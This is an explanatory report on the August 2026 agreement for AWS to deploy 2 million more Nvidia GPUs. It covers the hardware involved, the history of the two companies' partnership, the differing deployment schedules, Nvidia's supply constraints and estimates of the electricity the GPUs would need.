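# The August 2026 AWS–Nvidia Agreement: 2 Million More GPUs and a Wider AI Infrastructure Partnership

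## Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the parts of an AI data center

On August 26, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing subsidiary, and the chip designer Nvidia announced that AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use the large data center versions to train and run their models. The companies also agreed to work together on processors, memory, networking, AI data centers for the U.S. government, open models, data processing and robotics. Amazon described the agreement as a major expansion of a 16-year partnership.

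### What the two companies sell

AWS rents out computers. A customer picks a type of server and pays for the hours it runs, while AWS owns the machine and takes care of the building, electricity and repairs. AWS calls a rented server an instance, and the service that rents them Amazon EC2, for Elastic Compute Cloud. AWS also sells storage, databases and ready-made AI services, so many customers never deal with a server directly. AWS revenue grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Bishop reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026). That is a little under a quarter of the $201.9 billion in sales that Amazon (2026) reported for the whole company. AWS, Microsoft and Google are among the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale.

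Nvidia designs chips and relies on other companies to manufacture them. It made its name with graphics processors for PC games, but its data center business is now many times larger. In the three months to October 25, 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Hyperscalers, the small group of buyers that includes AWS, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data center revenue, or more than half, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing.

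Nvidia's product has also grown. In 2010 Nvidia supplied AWS with a processor that went into a server alongside Intel's. In 2026 a buyer can buy a whole cabinet, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which Nvidia supplies the GPUs (named Rubin), the general-purpose processors (named Vera), the links between them and much of the software that runs on them. Nvidia also sells network switches and publishes AI models and robotics software. AWS designs its own general-purpose processor (Graviton), network adapters and AI chip (Trainium), so the partners compete in several product lines.

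Jensen Huang, who spoke for Nvidia as its chief executive when it announced the agreement in August, resigned on November 12, 2026. Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and its board chair said he expected customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

### One request, from the processor to the cooling pipes

Agentic AI means models that act over many steps and use tools such as search, code and other programs. For example, an engineer might ask an AI agent to find out why the company's website slowed down overnight and propose a fix. The agent can look at the logs, run tests and try again when a test fails, while a plain chatbot could only offer general advice.

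The request first reaches a CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor found in every server. CPUs are good at varied work in which one step depends on the last. The CPU runs the agent's control program, which combines the engineer's words, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text called the prompt.

The CPU then sends the prompt to an accelerator, a chip built mainly for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or Amazon's Trainium. A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Running it means converting the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by those parameters, layer after layer. Most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do them at the same time. Computer graphics also requires many independent calculations. AWS's 2010 blog post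 *New EC2 Instance Type* described the GPU as a processor built to handle long streams of points, with wide, fast access to memory.

Developers set the parameters earlier, during training, by running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters a little at a time until its outputs improved. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers, such as the answer to the engineer's request.

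Inference has two steps. The accelerator first processes the entire prompt at once and keeps the intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, fetching parameters and cached results from memory again for every token. Calculating speed mostly limits the first step and memory speed mostly limits the second, so the two suit different amounts and even different kinds of hardware. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) described an AWS service that lets customers scale the steps separately and reuse work from earlier requests.

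This is why accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the accelerator, so that data travels only a short way over a very wide connection. HBM is fast, but its capacity is limited. The eight-GPU instances in Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Collaborate on Next Generation Infrastructure*, from March 2023, each had 640 gigabytes of HBM, or 80 per GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would not fit in that memory, because it takes up 1,000 gigabytes even without the KV cache.

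Engineers get around the limit by splitting a model across many accelerators. Each chip holds a share of the parameters, and the chips have to exchange partial results for every token, so the connection between them is as important as the chips. The links that join accelerators into one tightly connected system form the scale-up network, and Nvidia's version is NVLink. In the Vera Rubin servers that AWS began renting out on December 1, 2026, NVLink joins 72 GPUs, according to AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026). A cabinet wired like this is called a rack-scale system, and software can treat its accelerators as one large machine. Buck recommended these servers for models with several trillion parameters.

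Beyond the rack, the scale-out network joins many such systems, at lower speed per chip but over longer distances. AWS uses its own Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which lets programs on different servers exchange data without going through the operating system. AiSeek gave the capacity of one 72-GPU server as up to 115.2 terabits per second. That is 1.6 terabits per GPU, four times the figure for AWS's 2023 instances.

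Training depends most on this network. Thousands of accelerators work on the same model and must combine their results after every round of adjustments, so one slow connection can delay all of them. Inference has also begun to use it. In March 2026, AWS announced support for an Nvidia software library that moves the KV cache between machines over EFA (AWS, 2026). One group of chips can then process prompts while another generates the answers, and the groups can mix GPUs with Trainium.

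So far, the model has only produced an instruction to fetch last night's server logs, which a CPU carries out. The logs may be stored in Amazon S3, which holds very large numbers of files of any kind. AWS also offers a faster file system, FSx, for work such as training, where accelerators need a steady supply of data. The control program adds the logs to the prompt and sends it back to the accelerators. The model may then write a short program to test an explanation, and a CPU runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything outside. The loop can repeat dozens of times before the engineer gets an answer.

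An agent gives CPUs far more work than a chatbot does, and expensive GPUs sit idle between steps if the CPUs are slow. Nvidia makes this argument for selling its Vera CPU alongside its GPUs, and Amazon repeated it in August. Amazon added that reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results, needs the same kind of CPU work.

Other customers' programs run in the same building, often on the same type of machine. AWS keeps them apart with Nitro, a combination of dedicated hardware and a thin layer of software that divides servers into instances. Nitro also handles tasks such as network and storage traffic so that the main processor doesn't have to. AWS says the design prevents anyone, including its own staff, from accessing a customer's AI workloads and data.

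All these parts turn electricity into heat. Putting accelerators close together shortens the links between them but concentrates the heat, and past a certain density fans can't remove it well enough, so the rack needs liquid piped through it. In November 2023 AWS and Nvidia announced a 32-chip system that was to be the first liquid-cooled AI infrastructure on AWS. Power and cooling have since become part of the rack's design, and Nvidia has a network of suppliers that provides the frame, power delivery and cooling system together.

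Nvidia calls a data center built around all this equipment an "AI factory". AWS also uses the term for a product, AWS AI Factories, in which it installs and operates dedicated AI infrastructure in a customer's data center.

Physical AI, which means models for robots and other machines that act in the world, needs much of the same equipment. Such a model might take a camera image as input and produce an arm movement as output. Because mistakes can break things and real-world examples are slow to collect, developers generate some of the training data artificially and test the robot's behavior in simulation first, as Nvidia explained in its description of the tools it offers on AWS. Training and simulation run in the data center, but the robot also needs an onboard computer that can run the finished model quickly enough to act on its output.

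### From a pair of GPUs to whole racks, 2010 to 2026

AWS launched its first GPU instance on November 15, 2010. It had two Nvidia Tesla M2050 GPUs, each with 3 gigabytes of memory, and cost $2.10 an hour. Each account could rent eight instances, or 16 GPUs, before having to request more. Amazon (2010) marketed it for oil and gas exploration, graphics rendering and engineering design, with no upfront investment or long-term commitment. AWS and Nvidia now call it the world's first GPU-accelerated cloud instance. Scientific simulation, rather than AI, was the main use of Nvidia's computing software at the time, as Buck recalled in *NVIDIA A100 Launches on AWS*, which marked the instance's tenth anniversary.

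AWS added GPU instances slowly at first. It introduced one for cloud graphics in 2013, but the P2 of 2016 was its first new instance for general GPU computing since the original, according to TOP500 (2016), a site that covers supercomputers. More GPU instances followed in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to AWS's *High Performance Computing* page, and the P4 came in 2020.

By March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the two companies were advertising clusters of up to 20,000 H100 GPUs, then Nvidia's newest, for training large language models. Amazon named Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI among the expected customers. That November, AWS and Nvidia announced plans for Project Ceiba, a supercomputer with 16,384 Nvidia chips that AWS would host for Nvidia's researchers. The arrangement made Nvidia a customer of AWS as well as a supplier.

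At its annual re:Invent conference in December 2025, AWS agreed to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's program for letting other companies' chips use its NVLink connection. AWS said it would use NVLink Fusion with Trainium4, the next generation of its own AI chip, and with Graviton and Nitro. The partnership had until then mostly concerned Nvidia's chips in Amazon's cloud, but now Nvidia was also supplying technology for Amazon's chips. Nvidia described this as the first step of a collaboration over several generations. The companies also launched AWS AI Factories at the conference.

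AWS and Nvidia announced their March 2026 agreement at GTC, Nvidia's conference. AWS said it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year, and that the companies were working together on Nvidia's Spectrum network equipment. In August they announced the larger plan, saying demand had exceeded expectations. On December 1, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the re:Invent audience that AWS had already built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs, as Haranas reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026).

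### The eight parts of the agreement

The table lists what the companies announced in August 2026.

| Part | In plain words |
|---|---|
| GPUs | AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. |
| Processors | The companies are working to bring servers with Nvidia's Vera CPU to AWS, both paired with GPUs and on their own. |
| Memory | Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, will work with NVHBM, Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory, for use with Trainium. This adds to the earlier plan to connect Trainium through NVLink Fusion. |
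| Networking | The companies are developing ways to connect GPUs more efficiently for large training runs. |
| Government AI data centers | The companies plan to build AI factories for the U.S. government, with 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for classified work. |
| Open models | AWS offers Nvidia's Nemotron models, which customers can adapt for their own use, through its AI services. |
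| Data processing | AWS services use Nvidia's GPUs and software to prepare and search large collections of data faster. |
| Robotics | Amazon Robotics is adopting Nvidia's robot computers and simulation software for warehouse automation. |

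## The 2 million GPUs: which chips, by when and how firm the plan is

### More than 3 million GPUs in two announcements

AWS named two generations of chip, Blackwell and Rubin, for the more than 1 million GPUs in the March 2026 plan, but gave no end date. An Nvidia executive told Reuters that deliveries would continue through the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Nvidia and Amazon sign major chip deal for AI infrastructure*. For the 2 million GPUs announced in August, the joint press release named Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell; Rubin, Blackwell's successor; and Rubin Ultra, a larger Rubin that Nvidia has yet to release.

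Together the plans come to more than 3 million GPUs, if the second batch is in addition to the first. Amazon's announcement supports that reading, since it mentions the March plan and then gives the "additional" 2 million. Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* also treated the August plan as an addition. The total excludes the GPUs that AWS installed before 2026. AWS hasn't said how many older GPUs it will retire in the meantime, so its fleet may grow by less than 3 million.

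AWS treats a smaller chip, the RTX PRO 4500, separately from the three in the August plan. It offers the chip in G7 instances, which hold up to eight each and have been on sale since June 18, 2026. They suit lighter work such as translation, speech recognition and game streaming, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7 instances are now generally available* (2026). The RTX PRO 4500 belongs to the Blackwell generation, so AWS could conceivably count some toward its first million.

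Two of those three chips are already on AWS. Customers have been able to rent Blackwell Ultra since December 2, 2025, in systems with 1.5 times the GPU memory of the previous version, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). Rubin followed on December 1, 2026. Nvidia's roadmap puts Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next design, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). Part of the plan therefore depends on Nvidia releasing the third chip on time.

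The companies haven't said how the 2 million GPUs will divide among the three chips, and the split will greatly affect the total computing power. Buck said AWS's new Rubin servers have 2.3 times the computing power of the Blackwell Ultra servers, with 72 GPUs in each. At that ratio, 2 million Rubin chips could match 4.6 million Blackwell Ultra chips. AWS could meet its target with mostly Blackwell Ultra chips and get less than half the capacity of an all-Rubin purchase. Rubin's advantage also depends on the type of work. AWS chief executive Matt Garman put it at two and a half times for inference and nearly two times for training, Haranas reported.

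### What counts as one GPU

The number also depends on whether the companies count packages or dies. A GPU reaches the server as a package, a single component mounted on a circuit board. Each package contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Chip factories can print a die only up to a certain size, so designers of large accelerators connect several side by side so that software can use them as one chip. Each Blackwell or Rubin package contains two large dies.

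AWS counts each package as one GPU. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists a full server of the first Blackwell generation as 72 GPUs, although the server contains 144 of the large dies. AiSeek gave the same GPU count, 72, for the new Rubin servers.

Nvidia has been less consistent about what it counts as a GPU. At its March 2025 conference it said it would start counting dies, and it named the coming Rubin rack NVL144. It later went back to NVL72 for a rack with the same 72 packages. In the 2025 plan each Rubin Ultra package had four dies, so counting dies would give four times as many GPUs as counting packages, up from twice as many with Rubin.

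Amazon's announcement doesn't say whether the 2 million GPUs are packages or dies. They are probably packages, since AWS counted packages for its Rubin servers three months after the August announcement. In that case, each Rubin Ultra would count as one GPU, even though it could have up to twice as much silicon as a Rubin. If AWS switched to counting dies, 2 million could mean 1 million Rubin packages or as few as 500,000 Rubin Ultra packages. The first Rubin Ultra server that AWS lists will show whether it still counts packages.

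### Two schedules, five months apart

The two companies' press release gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for the GPUs. But a few hours later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that AWS was deploying them "starting this quarter through the second quarter of fiscal 2029", according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That means from the quarter that began in late July 2026 to late July 2028.

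| Speaker or document | Wording | Period in calendar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint press release, August 26, 2026 | "plans to deploy" | January 2027 to December 2028 |
| Kress, August 26, 2026 | "is deploying" | About August 2026 to July 2028 |
| Garman, December 1, 2026 | "plan to deploy" | "Over the next two years", or to about December 2028 |
| Buck of Nvidia, December 1, 2026 | "plans" | 2027 to 2028 |

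The dates may differ because Kress was describing when Nvidia ships the chips, and AWS when customers can use them. This would explain why both periods last two years but Nvidia's begins and ends about five months earlier. Nvidia reports its sales by fiscal quarter, so it would naturally plan shipments that way too. It began production shipments of the first Rubin systems in August 2026, and AWS opened its Rubin servers to customers after a similar delay of almost four months.

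This explanation has two problems. Kress said "deploying", although she spoke of "shipments" elsewhere on the same call, including for Nvidia's processors going to AWS. Installation also seems too quick to account for five months. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. AWS could still need longer if buildings or power connections are late.

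The discrepancy could also come from how the companies count the two overlapping batches. AWS may be assigning everything it installs in 2026 to the March plan and starting the new count in January 2027, while Nvidia counts from the date of the new agreement. Both this and the shipping explanation are inferences that neither company has confirmed.

In August 2028, the plan could be late by Nvidia's dates but on time by Amazon's. Spread evenly over two years, 2 million GPUs comes to 250,000 a quarter. At that rate, AWS would have received or installed roughly 400,000 by the end of 2026 on Kress's dates, but would have installed none on the press release's. Garman still spoke of 2 million "more" on December 1, which fits the later schedule, though he may simply have been repeating a round number.

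### How firm the plan is

Fierce Network called the plan an "order" in its headline, and Techzine used the same word for the first million. An order normally fixes a quantity, a price and delivery dates. The companies have announced a quantity and a two-year period. Amazon's announcement contains no price, no breakdown by year and no minimum that AWS must buy. (A later section estimates the cost.)

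Amazon's wording also varies within one page. Amazon writes in the takeaways at the top that AWS "will deploy" the GPUs, but the text below uses "plan" or "plans" both times it gives the number. Amazon uses weaker words for other parts of the agreement. The companies are "working to bring" Nvidia's Vera processors to AWS, and Nvidia's memory technology "would give" Trainium faster memory, which leaves open whether Amazon will ever use the technology. The GPU plan looks fairly firm by comparison because it has a number and an end date, and it mainly requires AWS to keep buying a type of product it already buys, whereas the memory project requires engineers to make something new work.

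The press release ends with a disclaimer about forward-looking statements. U.S. companies attach one to almost every announcement about the future because it gives them some legal protection if events turn out differently. Nvidia opened its August earnings call with a similar warning that its results "may differ materially" from what it expected, and said it had no duty to update its statements unless the law required it. The disclaimer means that the companies presented the 2 million as an expectation rather than a guarantee, but such standard language is not evidence of doubt about this plan.

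Kress came closer to describing actual purchases when she told analysts that Nvidia had already received purchase orders for Vera Rubin from "every major hyperscaler", a group that includes AWS. She also said Nvidia had given certain customers with strong credit ratings more time to pay for large purchases that would ship over several quarters. She didn't name those customers or say how many GPUs anyone had ordered. AWS has almost certainly ordered some Rubin systems, and it may have a contract for many more, but the companies' public statements don't establish that it has to take all 2 million.

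On the same call, Kress described other deals in stronger terms. She said OpenAI "has committed" to deploying Nvidia's equipment through 2030. Nvidia has also made "take-or-pay" commitments to some neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. These commitments require Nvidia to pay for part of a data center's capacity even if it doesn't use it. Kress described no comparable obligation for AWS.

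Nvidia has taken on large obligations to make the chips. Its supply and capacity commitments stood at $279 billion in August, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. By November they were $390 billion, apparently on the same basis, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These commitments show that Nvidia is preparing for sales on this scale and would carry much of the risk if its customers changed their minds. They don't show what AWS owes Nvidia, because they are debts to Nvidia's own suppliers and partners.

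For now that risk is probably small. Nvidia can't meet all the demand for its chips, so if AWS bought fewer, other customers would likely take the rest. The shortage also gives AWS incentives to reserve chips early and keep its place in the queue. A sharp fall in demand for AI would remove both, and the exact terms of any contract would then matter a great deal.

### How the plan compares with other deployments

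Companies give the size of their AI projects in dollars, gigawatts of power or chips, which makes the projects hard to compare. The table gives the size of every project in GPUs.

| Deployment | GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, August 2026 plan | 2 million | Stated by both companies |
| AWS, March 2026 plan | More than 1 million | Stated by AWS |
| OpenAI, first phase of the Portsmouth campus in Ohio | About 1.5 million | Stated by Nvidia, for one generation of equipment |
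| OpenAI, all existing and planned Nvidia commitments | Roughly 4.2 million | Converted from 12 gigawatts |
| One Microsoft data center | Hundreds of thousands | Stated by Nvidia |

The Portsmouth and OpenAI figures come from Nvidia's August call. Kress said the first phase at Portsmouth, with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, could use about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of equipment, or about 350,000 per gigawatt. Applying the same ratio to OpenAI's 12 gigawatts gives roughly 4.2 million GPUs. The true number may be higher, because part of the 12 gigawatts is already in place and older chips usually draw less power each.

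The Microsoft figure dates from May, when Nvidia executives called the site the world's most powerful AI data center, according to The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS's choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?*. AWS's August plan is several times larger, but AWS will spread the GPUs across its infrastructure worldwide, including 100,000 for the U.S. government.

AWS's combined plans of more than 3 million GPUs are twice the first phase at Portsmouth and somewhat smaller than OpenAI's total. The rows shouldn't be added together, because Portsmouth is probably part of OpenAI's 12 gigawatts, and a GPU that an AI developer rents from a cloud company can appear in both companies' totals. The periods also differ. OpenAI's commitments run to 2030, while AWS's August plan ends in 2028.

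### What AWS has installed by December 2026

Nvidia did not name AWS among the first clouds running Vera Rubin. In its August results, Nvidia listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as partners with racks in operation. It named the same five in its November highlights, republished in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia introduced both lists with "including", so AWS may have had racks running that Nvidia didn't mention. But by November 17, when Nvidia reported the later results, Oracle and Google had opened their Vera Rubin systems to customers and AWS had not.

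AWS caught up two weeks later, when it launched the 72-GPU servers and a smaller instance with eight Rubin GPUs. Buck wrote that the smaller one suits models of up to about 1 trillion parameters and has 2.6 times the computing power of its Blackwell Ultra predecessor. The launch confirms that AWS runs Vera Rubin, but neither Garman nor Buck said how many Rubin GPUs AWS had installed or how much of the March plan it had completed.

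Jensen Huang's resignation in November doesn't appear to have changed the plan. Five days later, Kress told investors that Nvidia's commitment to customers "will not change", and both companies repeated the 2 million figure on December 1.

### The shortage at Nvidia

The more immediate threat to the schedule is supply. In August Kress forecast that Nvidia's revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027, the first year of the plan on Amazon's dates. She said that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth but that Nvidia couldn't get enough supply to deliver it. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028.

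On November 17 she raised the forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If demand has stayed the same, then for every $200 that customers want to spend in fiscal 2028, Nvidia now expects to deliver $175 worth of products, up from $170 in August. That would still leave about an eighth of the demand unmet. Nvidia is also raising prices from the start of that fiscal year, so revenue will grow faster than the number of GPUs if the mix of products stays the same.

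Memory is one of the main constraints. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" in August and said Nvidia was working with all three major memory suppliers to increase capacity. Nvidia has since announced plans with several other manufacturing partners to expand production, and its supply agreements now extend to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. On the August call, Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years before they can install anything. AWS could therefore receive its GPUs on time but not yet have the data centers to run them.

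Even so, production of the new chips is growing quickly. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the three months to October 25, its first quarter of large-scale sales, according to Shilov. That is about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter, close to the 20% Kress forecast. If supply keeps growing and the shortage eases in 2028, AWS will probably install more of the 2 million GPUs in the second half of the plan than in the first.

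The plan depends heavily on how Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers. In August Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to account for most of the next quarter's growth, and expected growth in sales to hyperscalers to pick up again only in the quarter after that. Instead, sales to hyperscalers rose 23% in the next quarter, from $49 billion to $60.1 billion, while the rest of the data center business grew about 19%. So the largest cloud companies, as a group, were getting more equipment sooner than Nvidia had expected. The figures don't show how much of it went to AWS.

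## How much electricity 2 million GPUs need

Amazon gave chip numbers and dates in its August announcement, but neither company has said how much electricity the 2 million GPUs will use. Public figures for similar equipment suggest that the GPUs will need between 6 and 9 gigawatts, including cooling and the machines around them. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

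### Two ways to estimate the power

On NVIDIA's August call, Kress gave figures of 4.25 gigawatts and about 1.5 million GPUs for the whole Portsmouth campus, or about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a quick estimate for 2 million GPUs is 5.7 gigawatts.

The slower way is to start from a single rack and add everything it depends on.

| GPU | Power per rack | GPUs per rack | Power per GPU | With other equipment and cooling |
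|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | About 135 kW | 72 | 1.9 kW | 2.4 kW |
| Rubin | About 210 kW | 72 | 2.9 kW | 3.7 kW |
| Rubin Ultra | About 600 kW | 144 | 4.2 kW | 5.2 kW |

The Blackwell Ultra figure is typical of server makers' specifications. Industry estimates for Rubin run from about 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs the chips, and 210 is the midpoint. Nvidia gave the Rubin Ultra figure in March 2025 for a planned rack of 144 GPU packages and may have changed the design since.

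The last column adds an assumed 10% for network switches, storage and ordinary servers outside the rack, and 14% for cooling and electrical losses. AWS reported that its data centers use an average of 1.14 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. The average covers all of AWS's data centers, so the newest ones could do better or worse.

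The total depends on AWS's undisclosed mix of the three chips. The mixes below are illustrations. The middle one assumes mostly Rubin because Nvidia is already producing it in volume and Rubin Ultra isn't due until 2027.

| Mix | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Power for 2 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.3 GW |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.4 GW |
| High | 10% | 40% | 50% | 8.6 GW |

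Even the low mix gives a higher figure than the 5.7 gigawatts from the campus method. The most likely reason is that Kress was counting only the power that reaches the computing equipment. The racks in the middle mix alone draw 5.9 gigawatts, which is close to the campus figure, and adding AWS's cooling overhead to the campus figure raises it to 6.5 gigawatts. Kress also gave a single round number for all generations of equipment, although the power per GPU more than doubles between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra. At 4.2 kilowatts each, 4.25 gigawatts would run only about 1 million Rubin Ultra GPUs, with nothing left for cooling.

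The rack method probably overestimates the power, because manufacturers rate a rack near the most it can draw and thousands of racks rarely peak at the same moment. Operators can also cap the power of each chip and accept slightly slower work. The calculations below use 7.4 gigawatts, with a range of 5.7 to 8.6. They assume that AWS counts each package as one GPU. If it counted dies, the power would fall by about half or more.

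Rubin has 2.3 times the computing power of Blackwell Ultra and uses about 1.6 times the electricity, so a Rubin server does roughly 1.4 times as much computing per kilowatt-hour. Kress claimed a far larger gain, 30 times the output per megawatt. The difference must come mostly from memory, networking and software in particular kinds of inference, because the extra computing power can't account for it. Greater efficiency won't reduce AWS's electricity needs under this plan, because the plan fixes the number of chips rather than the amount of work they do.

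### A year of electricity

A data center needs a connection big enough for its peak demand, but its average use is lower because chips wait for data, sit idle between jobs or stop for repairs. If the GPUs and their supporting equipment average 70% of their 7.4-gigawatt maximum, they will use about 45 terawatt-hours a year, with a range of 35 to 53. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The 70% is an assumption too, and each 10-percentage-point change in it moves the middle figure by about 6.5 terawatt-hours.

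Portugal uses a little over 50 terawatt-hours a year. The United States uses roughly 4,000. AWS won't put all of the GPUs there, but if it did, they would add a little over 1% to that total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that all US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. AWS's 2 million GPUs would use about a quarter as much.

The GPUs would draw an average of 5.2 gigawatts, about as much as almost 4 million U.S. homes, based on a rule of thumb of 750,000 homes per gigawatt from a Reuters story in Pakistan Today (2025). AWS would reach that level only when all the chips were running, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

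### How this compares with AWS's power capacity

AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, according to Amazon's summary of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 shareholder letter. Adding 7.4 gigawatts for this plan over two years would mean 3.7 gigawatts a year, nearly as much as AWS added for all purposes in 2025.

Amazon didn't give the total that it meant to double, but its executives have said enough to establish a minimum. "We're now double the power capacity that AWS was in 2022," Jassy said in October 2025, as quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. AWS had therefore added half of its capacity since 2022. Amazon had added 3.8 gigawatts in the previous 12 months, so that half was at least 3.8 gigawatts and the total was at least 7.6. It planned to add at least another gigawatt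 by the end of the year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, which would bring the total to at least 8.6 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because AWS was also building in 2023 and 2024.

To double its power capacity by the end of 2027, AWS must add at least 8.6 gigawatts. If it installs the GPUs at an even pace from January 2027, it will have half of them by the end of that year, and they will need 3.7 gigawatts. That is about 43% of the 8.6 gigawatts, and a smaller share of the growth if AWS started from a larger total.

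AWS needs the rest for other customers and chips. The March plan for more than 1 million GPUs would take about 3 gigawatts if AWS split it evenly between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. Amazon has also promised OpenAI about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts. Together with the 2 million GPUs, that makes about 17 gigawatts, or twice the minimum growth. This doesn't mean AWS will fall short, because Anthropic's 5 gigawatts is a ceiling, AWS already has some of this equipment, and several of the commitments run past 2027. But it suggests that AWS must keep growing quickly after it reaches its doubling target, or delay some of its plans.

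Replacing old chips will free only a little of the electricity the new GPUs need. Kress said one site can house several generations of equipment over 20 years, and Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five or six years. The machines due for retirement in 2027 and 2028 therefore date from about 2021 to 2023, mostly before the AI boom, when AWS was installing far fewer accelerators.

Installing the GPUs on schedule looks easier than powering them. In October 2026, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, counting all makes. The Nvidia plan requires 1 million a year, so AWS's crews already work fast enough, but the chips they will be installing need more electricity than most of today's.

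In December, AWS's infrastructure chief, Prasad Kalyanaraman, said the company expected its infrastructure footprint to be double its previous size by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If he meant power capacity and was comparing it with a year earlier, AWS would be a year ahead of its 2027 target. But he could equally have meant floor space, or a comparison with an earlier date, so the 2027 target, though older, remains the better guide.

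### What has to be in place before a GPU can run

A new site first needs a grid connection. The developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry it. For a large campus they usually can't, so the utility has to build new ones, which requires land, permits and often a regulator's approval. In northern Virginia, where AWS has its largest cluster of data centers, Dominion Energy said in 2024 that the biggest new projects might wait up to seven years. In late 2025 Amazon complained to Oregon's utility regulator that PacifiCorp had failed to provide the power it had agreed to supply to new campuses in the state.

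A grid connection doesn't help much if the region has too few power plants. Wind, solar and batteries are the fastest to build, but data centers run day and night, so the grid needs another source for long stretches without wind or sun. Many utilities have turned to gas, but by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines were waiting several years for delivery. New nuclear plants take even longer. Any data center AWS wants to switch on by 2028 will therefore depend mainly on existing power plants and those under construction before the August announcement.

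Transformers are another bottleneck. Electricity travels long distances at very high voltage, which transformers lower in stages to a level servers can use. The largest transformers are built to order, weigh hundreds of tons and come from a small number of factories. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, or about two and a half years. At that pace, one ordered on the day of the AWS announcement would arrive in early 2029, after the plan ends, so AWS must rely heavily on equipment that it or its utilities ordered earlier.

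Heat is the constraint inside the building. A 135-kilowatt rack already needs liquid cooling, and the planned Rubin Ultra rack would give off more than four times as much heat. AWS said in 2025 that building new liquid-cooled data centers for Blackwell would have taken too long. To use existing buildings instead, it designed a heat exchanger that stands in the row beside the racks and cools the liquid with the room's air. That approach gets harder as racks get hotter, and a room that suits Blackwell Ultra may need new pipes and power lines to take Rubin Ultra.

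Construction is the part AWS controls most directly, and it has sped up. AWS can now open a data center room in about a year, down from about 30 months, according to EconoTimes. Factories complete about half the electrical and mechanical assembly while builders are still preparing the site. AWS expected to open more than 20 rooms a week in 2026. A room started as late as the end of 2027 could therefore still be ready for the last GPUs, if the electricity was available by then.

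AWS also said it was gaining 750 megawatts of usable capacity a year at sites it already owned by changing how it routes power and where it places customers' instances. In the middle mix, that would run about 200,000 GPUs a year, or a fifth of what the plan requires, without new grid connections. But the power is probably scattered across many older rooms, so it may be more useful for ordinary servers. Using it for those would free space in newer buildings for the GPUs.

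Of these constraints, the grid connection and the power supply seem most likely to delay the plan. AWS can shorten construction by spending more money and redesigning its rooms, but it can't do much about a utility's building schedule or a turbine maker's backlog. The two-year plan is feasible only because AWS secured much of the power before it announced the chips.

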